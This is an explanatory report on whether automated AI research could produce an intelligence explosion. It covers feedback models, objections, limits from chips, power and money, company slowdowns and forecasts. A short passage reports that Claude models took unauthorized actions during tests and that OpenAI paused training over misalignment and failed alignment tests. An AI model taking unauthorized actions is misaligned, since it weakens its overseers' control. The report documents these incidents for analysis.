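Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback at companies today, where people still do much of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same kind of score that METR used at Anthropic, and ask how much each extra point speeds up research.

In their calculation, roughly, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If each point made research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points would roughly double productivity. With r = 1, that would be just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the last one, and any larger gain would cause a self-sustaining acceleration. From engineers' reports since the launch of coding agents, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually added around 9%, so 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half.

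On these figures, the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger. This conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which the feedback has already passed. If they improve 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is 18%. The 9% figure is also doubtful, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

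Feedback below the threshold can still be powerful. With r = 1 and a gain of 9% a point, it would eventually more than double the pace of algorithmic progress, provided staff and chips kept growing as before. The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic is therefore consistent with feedback that could never sustain itself.

The acceleration could also be limited to certain skills. AI might get rapidly better at optimizing algorithms, and at other work where a program can check the answer, while improving much more slowly at the rest of what people do. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this narrow progress is enough to sustain the feedback, which depends only on skill at improving algorithms. Such an explosion wouldn't necessarily produce a superintelligence.

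Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that progress would spread because new learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also generates images well. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the same methods proved useful elsewhere. These are good examples, but in each case people also supplied suitable data for the new uses. Such data may be hard to get for subjects like biology, where tests are slow and expensive.

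### Accelerations that end or spread

Even if the feedback becomes self-sustaining, it may not stay that way. Suppose that training a model requires two steps that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a thousand times as efficient nearly halves the total, but improving it further saves almost nothing. Some improvements also have a limit. If the low-level code that runs on a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, it can never become more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others, so they think progress is likely to come in "growth spurts".

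Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares self-improvement to the spread of a disease. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and self-improvement sustains itself if each improvement leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next cycle. For example, if an improvement could raise research productivity by 10%, but only 60% of that gain survives testing, review and integration into the next model, the real gain is 6%. If the same step also makes further progress 5% harder, the reproduction number is 6 divided by 5, or 1.2, which is above 1, so the feedback amplifies itself.

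In this model, buying more chips or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. A company can therefore improve its AI very quickly while the gains from the feedback are dying out, or pass the threshold without any visible change at first. We can't tell which is happening from the slope of a benchmark chart.

The time between one model and the next also limits how fast the gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however fast the research is within each cycle. Ord's generation time sets the same limit, but in Burtsev's model the process can also stop, because research gets harder as a company nears the limit of its current approach. With Burtsev's reference settings and a feedback gain of 5, the reproduction number would start at 2.5 and fall below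 1 once the company was more than 60% of the way to that limit. A new approach could then start the process again.

Several companies can also sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone. For example, each improvement at one of two companies might lead to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared software or people changing jobs. Neither company would pass the threshold alone, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1. An assessment of a single company, such as METR's at Anthropic, could miss this.

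Burtsev doesn't estimate the reproduction number or say when it might pass 1. The model's scenarios illustrate how the feedback could behave and are not forecasts.

### Naam's case against an explosion

The writer Ramez Naam is usually an optimist about technology, but he doubts that even fully automated AI research would create a runaway feedback loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself.

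He begins with the difference between benchmarks and real research. AI is already superhuman in narrow areas, but OpenAI's own records show that it reliably completes only short pieces of research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds that agents are good at optimizing a single measure, whereas the best researchers have to balance many measures and make many ideas work together. According to the essay, over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage after pretraining, lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things.

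Patel replied that programs can check many results in AI research, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that somebody still has to turn vague goals into good measures and collect the training data, and that this is most of the work. Patel answered with a study he had paid for, which looked at pretraining between 2019 and 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from AI-generated text, and machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field.

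This is a strong answer for pretraining, where a test on a small model can show whether a filter helps. It is weaker for the balancing that *Lossy self-improvement* describes, because no single score measures how well it is done. For now, Naam is right about what AI can do reliably, though OpenAI's agents are improving fast.

Naam's next premise is that impressive numbers about AI translate into much smaller gains in research, and that these gains shrink as AI improves, so that each increase in capability produces less of a speedup (as summarized in Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). Nobody seriously disputes that much of the gain in coding is lost before it becomes research progress. But Cunningham and colleagues report that each point of capability has recently been adding more to research than before, which conflicts with the claim that the gains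 are shrinking. Automation gives a reason to expect this increase. While people still do half of the work, a faster AI spends much of its time waiting for them, and each task AI takes over shortens the wait.

He also argues that progress takes exponentially more money, chips and people, so better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, likewise find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

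It is well established that ideas get harder to find, but this doesn't show that r is below 1. Every model in this debate already assumes that ideas get harder to find. If research effort triples each year and efficiency improves fivefold, r is about 1.5, yet steady progress requires three times as much effort every year. An explosion requires the difficulty of finding ideas to grow more slowly than AI labor, and rising difficulty alone doesn't show whether it does. Naam's point is a better argument against expecting a large acceleration soon, because part of AI's help will go toward offsetting harder problems.

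Another of Naam's premises was that there was no sign yet of acceleration. About six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. That makes the premise much weaker, but it doesn't prove that the feedback can sustain itself.

Naam estimates that the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. He uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, who put the gap at only about 1.7-fold. They estimate that each point of capability makes research 9% more productive, against a threshold of 15%. With that threshold, Naam's estimate would mean a gain of only 1.5 to 3% per point. That would be hard to reconcile with the gains that engineers report, even if those reports are greatly exaggerated, but it is less far-fetched if a shortage of chips for experiments wastes most of the gains. Naam says he could be wrong, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI,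 and asks for better data.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would add as much as many people expect. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level. Duplicated work could greatly reduce the benefit. If λ is one half, a hundred times as many agents produce only ten times as much useful research. But estimates of r from historical data already include duplication among human researchers, so duplication is a reason to lower them only if AI agents duplicate one another's work more than people do. That is plausible for copies of a single model, which tend to produce similar ideas.

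### Chollet's objections

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected the idea of an explosion on more general grounds in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that all intelligence is specialized and that there is no general problem-solving ability that one could simply increase. A human brain, in his view, works well because it has a human body and develops in a human culture.

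Some of Chollet's argument no longer holds up. AI models have no body or childhood, yet they now solve mathematical problems that the best human mathematicians failed to solve for decades. They did learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so he was right that intelligence needs a culture to draw on. But the feedback requires only that AI be good at AI research, which is specialized work in exactly the sense he meant.

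He also argued that circumstances limit what even a very intelligent person can achieve. Most people with exceptionally high IQs do nothing extraordinary, and no single human brain has designed anything more intelligent than itself. Advances come from very many people who use their civilization's books, tools and institutions and build on one another's work. A single superhuman machine would be only one more contributor. This is a serious objection to Good's version of the argument, in which one machine designs its successor. It matters less for the present version, in which a company runs a very large number of AI researchers with access to its tools, records and chips. They would still depend on the rest of civilization for new chips and for data from the physical world.

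Chollet's most important argument is about science as a whole, which he regarded as self-improving because discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. He thought that if self-improving systems explode, science should have done so long ago. But he said the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially while progress has been roughly linear. New bottlenecks keep appearing, and each field uses up its easier discoveries.

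Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Anthropic's capability scores rise by a roughly constant number of points a year for long periods, while the effective compute behind them multiplies. Constant yearly gains in score can therefore accompany exponential growth in what a model can do with a given number of chips.

Feedback is also much weaker in science than it would be in automated AI research. A better theory of gravity doesn't create more physicists, and training a new physicist takes over twenty years, whereas a more efficient AI model gives a company more AI researchers as soon as it starts using the model. This is why estimates of r for AI don't simply follow from the history of physics or medicine. But AI researchers will still need chips to run experiments, however many of them there are, just as science still needed telescopes and particle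 accelerators after the number of researchers grew.

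## What could slow it: chips, electricity, money and deliberate delay

If AI research speeds up sharply in the next year or two, shortages of chips and electricity probably won't stop it, because most of the hardware it would use already exists or is on order. These limits matter much more if superintelligence is five or ten years away. Money could run short sooner. Companies and governments can also slow the work on purpose, but companies have so far delayed it by only days or weeks.

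### Chips

The supply of AI chips is still growing very fast, though more slowly than before. Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The capacity that companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. The total can't grow faster than the additions for long, so its growth should also fall toward 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in these additions is slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

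Chip production can also rise quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The third-quarter shipments equal about an eighth of the world's AI computing capacity in January.

Raising chip output much further requires new factories. A factory for advanced chips usually takes around three years to produce much, and each chip then takes months to make. A factory ordered today will therefore add little to supply before 2030.

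Existing chips leave plenty of room for larger training runs. Our World in Data lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as having the highest estimated training compute, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. At realistic efficiency, all the AI chips in the world in January could have done that many calculations in about two days. But no company owns more than a fraction of those chips, and most of them are used to serve customers. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so a company that gives more chips to research has to turn away more paying customers.

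Raw chip figures overstate the shortage, because newer chips are better suited to running AI agents. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for this work grew nearly twice as much as raw computing capacity. The leading companies can also buy a larger share of the supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

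Genewein and colleagues use growth rates of 3.75-fold a year for training compute and threefold a year for algorithmic improvement. We can estimate the delay from a slowdown in chips with these rates. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take, with their figure for algorithms and with the tenfold estimate from 2026.

| Yearly growth in training compute | If algorithms improve threefold a year | If they improve tenfold a year |
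|---|---|---|
| 3.75-fold (recent trend) | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 2.5-fold (growth in chip sales since 2024) | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.5-fold (cheaper chips, but no extra spending) | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| None | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |

The faster software improves, the shorter the delay from a chip shortage. The real delays would be longer than these, because researchers with fewer new chips would also run fewer experiments, which would slow the improvement of algorithms.

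### Electricity

The AI chips in use in January needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the worldwide figure at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's consumption.

If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and each calculation takes 30% less energy every year, AI would need nearly 300 gigawatts by January 2030, more than half of current average US electricity use. If capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, AI would need about 90 gigawatts. Building 90 gigawatts of supply in three years would be hard but conceivable. Building nearly 300 looks out of reach, so electricity is likely to slow the growth of computing by the end of the decade unless something else slows it first.

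So far, builders have kept up. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A data center typically takes a year or two to build. A new transmission line can take much longer because it needs permits along its whole route, so some companies generate power on site instead.

Governments can shorten the wait for permits. A bill that reached the floor of the US Senate in November would reform how the country plans and builds transmission lines. Vladeck (2026), in *Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, calls those reforms long overdue but objects that the bill would also sharply limit what courts can do about unlawful environmental decisions. Even if the bill becomes law, the first new lines are years away.

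### Why software could run ahead for a time

A company can install a better algorithm on all its chips within days, but a better chip design has to be manufactured first. Chan and colleagues calculate that, under favorable conditions, the pace of research could rise tenfold in a year and a half if AI took it over. A chip factory started at the beginning of that period would still be unfinished at the end, so the whole acceleration would happen on chips that companies already owned or had ordered.

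The company could hit the hardware limit at several points. Its experiments might need more chips than it has, in which case the acceleration would be weak from the start. Otherwise, it might not hit the limit until it had used up the easy efficiency gains or needed to try a promising method in a training run larger than any before it. It would then have to wait for new chips and power like everyone else. By then its AI might be good enough to help design the factories, but permits and construction would still take months or years.

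A shortage of chips could hold AI just below the level of top researchers for several years, or it could have almost no effect until AI had passed that level.

### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Tom's Hardware put the four companies' 2025 spending at about $410 billion. Not all of this spending is on AI, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

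Such growth can't last long. If spending kept rising by two thirds a year, as the growth in chip sales requires, the four companies would spend about $3.4 trillion in 2029, roughly a tenth of today's US economy. In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending by these four and Oracle to exceed the cash their operations generate in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

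Lower share prices make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money, though they don't reduce the cash the companies already have. AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026). Lenders may also ask for higher interest if they start to doubt that data centers will pay for themselves.

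Even a severe drop in funding would take time to slow AI. Companies have already signed contracts for chips, buildings and power, so cuts decided this winter would mostly affect the computing available in 2028. If spending then stayed flat, training compute would still grow about 1.5-fold a year as chips got cheaper. By the table above, a gain that now takes 2.9 years would take 4.6, a delay of 1.7 years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the delay would be about eight months.

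A crash could do more damage if it bankrupted a leading developer or frightened investors away for a decade. But it would also free up chips that other customers no longer wanted, which a developer with enough money could buy cheaply. On current evidence, the autumn's fall could mean less computing from 2028 onward, but it isn't a reason to expect much less in 2027.

### Training runs and tests that take time

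Adding researchers, human or artificial, can't make a three-month training run finish in a week. If superintelligence were five generations of models away, and each needed its own three-month run, the runs alone would take fifteen months, or less if companies kept improving the same model.

Tests in the real world may cause longer delays. A company can check within hours whether a change makes a model better at predicting text, but finding out whether a model gives good business advice takes months, because somebody has to follow the advice and see what happens. *AI Takeoff*, a forum post (ronbodkin, 2026), modifies the AI Futures Project's model to include this difference. In that version, AI quickly gets better at predicting whether a small experiment will work at full scale, but improves only a sixth as fast at judging whether a better test score means a more useful model.

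This change alone delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the AI Futures Project's milestone for beating leading specialists at nearly all mental work, by 20 months. That is longer than the modeled delay from any of the company measures described below. But the one-sixth is an assumption, and nobody has good data on how fast this kind of judgment improves. The delay would shrink if AI learned such judgment from records of past projects, or if skill at AI research didn't depend on it much.

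Many other slow processes would delay the effects of superintelligence but not its arrival. Anthropic points out that no amount of intelligence removes the need to wait decades to see what a drug does over that time. An AI company doesn't need those results to build its next model.

### What companies have done to slow down

OpenAI slowed down first. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI decided to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Heath (2026) reported that the largest such run was still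 on hold on August 21 while the company studied what Sam Altman called "various degrees of misalignment".

GPT-6 Astra still came out in September. OpenAI then shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether it does what people intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so the public waited only a few weeks longer for a better model. Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily slow research, since most of the work on the next model can continue.

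Safety measures also use computing power. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. SmarterX quotes Altman as writing, "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress." The extra demand is modest for now, because the monitoring covers only part of what OpenAI runs and the world's computing capacity, growing 3.3-fold a year, increases by 20% in about eight weeks.

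Anthropic paused training in some environments after Claude models took unauthorized actions during tests, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

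In November, Amodei announced a longer delay, with Anthropic putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants AI development to slow down but considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage describing six weeks as very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

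The AI Futures Project estimates that this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Researchers still have their current models and can keep looking for better methods to use in the January run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of progress is worth about 14% more compute, and if they improve tenfold, about 30%. The next model will arrive later but should be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

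A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later training stages anyway. Outsiders can't check this, but if it's true, the delay set Anthropic back even less than six weeks.

### Waiting periods and shared limits

Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily. A waiting period keeps the AI doing the research always somewhat out of date, so it affects the feedback loop in a way that a single late training run does not.

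Lifland estimates how much this wait would delay two of the AI Futures Project's milestones if companies applied it to every improved model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use that group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
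| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | No estimate |

The total delay can exceed the waiting period because each model arrives late and then has to wait. Still, four months is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year on its capability index, a model 60 days older is about five points weaker.

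A longer wait would slow progress more. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) mentions an AI Futures Project proposal that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. To enforce a wait, the post describes having the developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact model, and the waiting period would start that day. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes requiring companies to release each model to the public for 90 days before using it to build a successor, so that many more people could look for faults.

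OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to train models past a certain pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor AI better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is willing to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One difficulty is that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think later training may already be able to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

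They also point out that companies could cheat. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, but it might still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

A bigger problem is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in place. If algorithms improved threefold during a one-year freeze, the first company to resume training could get three times as much out of the same chips and quickly make up much of the lost year. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, because the extra time would be useful even if progress was faster afterwards, but they would add limits on algorithm research. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research,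 which would also slow the search for better algorithms.

An American slowdown also can't last much longer than the American lead unless China joins it. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, while Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risks very small. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It admits this would be hard to arrange, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and anyone who secretly continued might take the lead. Chips, however, are concentrated in a few places. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so those two governments could slow most of the world's AI development if they agreed to.

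### What would delay superintelligence until 2045

In the first of the three futures Anthropic describes, the trend stalls. Progress that looks exponential may turn out to be an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The judgment that makes a great researcher might not come from more compute and data, in which case developers would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. Chips and electricity could also run short, or a shock could cut the supply of either.

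Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure, including less tangible ones such as code quality, has followed the same upward curve without bending. Later evidence supports this view. Cotra and Denain reported that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is good evidence that a stall has not already begun, but weaker evidence about 2028 or 2030, because an S-curve looks much like an exponential until it is close to bending.

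Even in a slowdown lasting until 2045, effective compute could grow a great deal. If training compute and algorithms each improved only 1.5-fold a year from January 2027, effective compute would still grow about two-million-fold by January 2045. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, the same gain would take a little over six years. At this slower pace, superintelligence would arrive around 2045 if it needed about two million times more effective compute, and by the middle of 2035 if it needed only a thousand times more.

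If no amount of compute is enough, the date depends on when someone finds the missing idea. Anthropic says paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. If superintelligence didn't arrive until 2045, nobody would have found the right idea for eighteen years, despite having AI to help search and far more researchers and chips than the field had when it produced the transformer. That could happen, especially if several ideas are missing, or if a crash drove money out of the field, as happened in the 1970s and late 1980s.

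An international agreement could also delay superintelligence until 2045. It would have to hold for most of two decades. Unless it also restricted chips and research into algorithms, breaking it would become cheaper every year.

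## What dates forecasters give, and how good such forecasts have been

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while a large survey of AI researchers put the automation of every human job in 2116. Much of the gap between such dates comes from forecasters predicting different things and stating their predictions differently, though they also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

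### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible dates. In August 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues published distributions for the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. People often repeat only the median, or middle date, which in this case leaves out the 10% chance Lifland gave to a wait of more than 44 years.

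The median can be well after the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and less to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. This difference has caused a lot of confusion about the best-known scenario in the debate. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional company whose AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

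Forecasts are also conditional. The August distributions assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If governments paused AI development next month, the Automated Coder would arrive later than Lifland's median, but the delay would not show that he had misjudged the technology.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts in October 2023, received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conference proceedings, about 15% of those contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results two years later in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

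Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year by which the probability of each milestone reached 50% in the combined forecast.

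| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two dates are about 70 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks. Nobody knows why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that people in the occupations group first had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated.

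A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated when the chance would reach set levels, such as 50%. The other half estimated the chance by set years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years, or by 2040, and the second group's in 34 years, or by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

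The shift in the forecast from 2060 to 2047 still reflects a real change of opinion, since AI Impacts asked both versions of the question in both years. But the exact year means little, because rephrasing the question moves it by 17 years.

Respondents expected superintelligence to take longer. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% within thirty years. They gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct.

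These opinions are three years old and predate both reasoning models and useful coding agents. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a newer survey wave from December 2024 with over 1,000 respondents. Their median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but an AI did so in September 2026.

### Panels and forecasting markets

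The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, other specialists and superforecasters every month. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey round of April and May 2026.

The panel's definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

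The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

One of LEAP's better-known results shows how easily people misread such questions. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" progress scenario best matched the state of AI. Their forecast was 23%, which the panel's first report presented as the chance of that scenario by 2030. A panelist who thought rapid progress almost impossible could still have answered 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to overestimate AI's progress. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

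The experts' long-term dates are hard to reconcile with recent trends. They gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. During the survey, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, horizons would reach eight hours in early 2027, so the experts could be right only if progress slowed sharply.

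In a pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute also asked a much smaller group, eight experts and ten superforecasters, directly about automated AI research (METR, 2025). The group estimated how likely it was that the progress AI made between 2018 and 2024 would be compressed into two years, which would be three times the old pace. The estimate rose to only 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). By comparison, METR has since estimated a twofold pace at Anthropic.

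Prediction markets give earlier dates than either survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, found that markets and models based on computing power both had central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Some questions on forecasting sites use a much less demanding definition of AGI, which helps explain why Kurzweil could cite a Metaculus consensus date as early as 2026.

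### Interviews with researchers

Surveys show what people predict but less about why. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of their own work. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed.

Seventeen of the 25 people interviewed expected roughly the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what happens after that. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven interviewees mentioned limited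 computing power and five mentioned limited data.

Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas AI models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would have more trouble telling which were good.

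The interviewees also explained one another's views. Company researchers said they had watched several years of confident objections prove wrong. Some added that strong believers in rapid progress often leave universities for the companies. More skeptical interviewees pointed out that companies need to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. One academic said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups therefore have social as well as technical reasons for their opinions, so a majority in either group is weak evidence.

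Seventeen people expected companies to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves. If so, outside forecasters would have to rely on older models and whatever the companies publish.

### How the AI Futures Project calculates a date

The AI Futures Project uses a computer model, so readers can see which assumptions produce its dates. The method has five steps:

1. Choose something measurable, such as METR's time horizon, and estimate what level of it an Automated Coder would have.
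2. Use the recent trend to estimate how much effective compute, the combined result of more computation and better algorithms, a model needs to reach that level.
3. Project the growth of training compute, research staff and chips for experiments.
4. At each point in time, work out how much the current AI speeds up research, and let the faster research improve algorithms sooner. This is the automation feedback.
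5. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a distribution of dates.

After the Automated Coder, the model tracks the growth of research taste up to the Superhuman AI Researcher and then to more general systems. Since August, it has also assumed that software improvements take effect only after a new training run, which makes extremely fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters then adjust the results for anything they think the model leaves out.

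The first version relied on time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon would let an AI replace a software team, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August the group added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster those companies' software engineers work with AI.

A simple version of the uplift method shows how the extrapolation works. If AI gave no help at all, uplift would be 1, so the model tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially. The time until the Automated Coder is then:

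t = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated today's uplift (u) at 2, the doubling time (D) at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder (U) at 20. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

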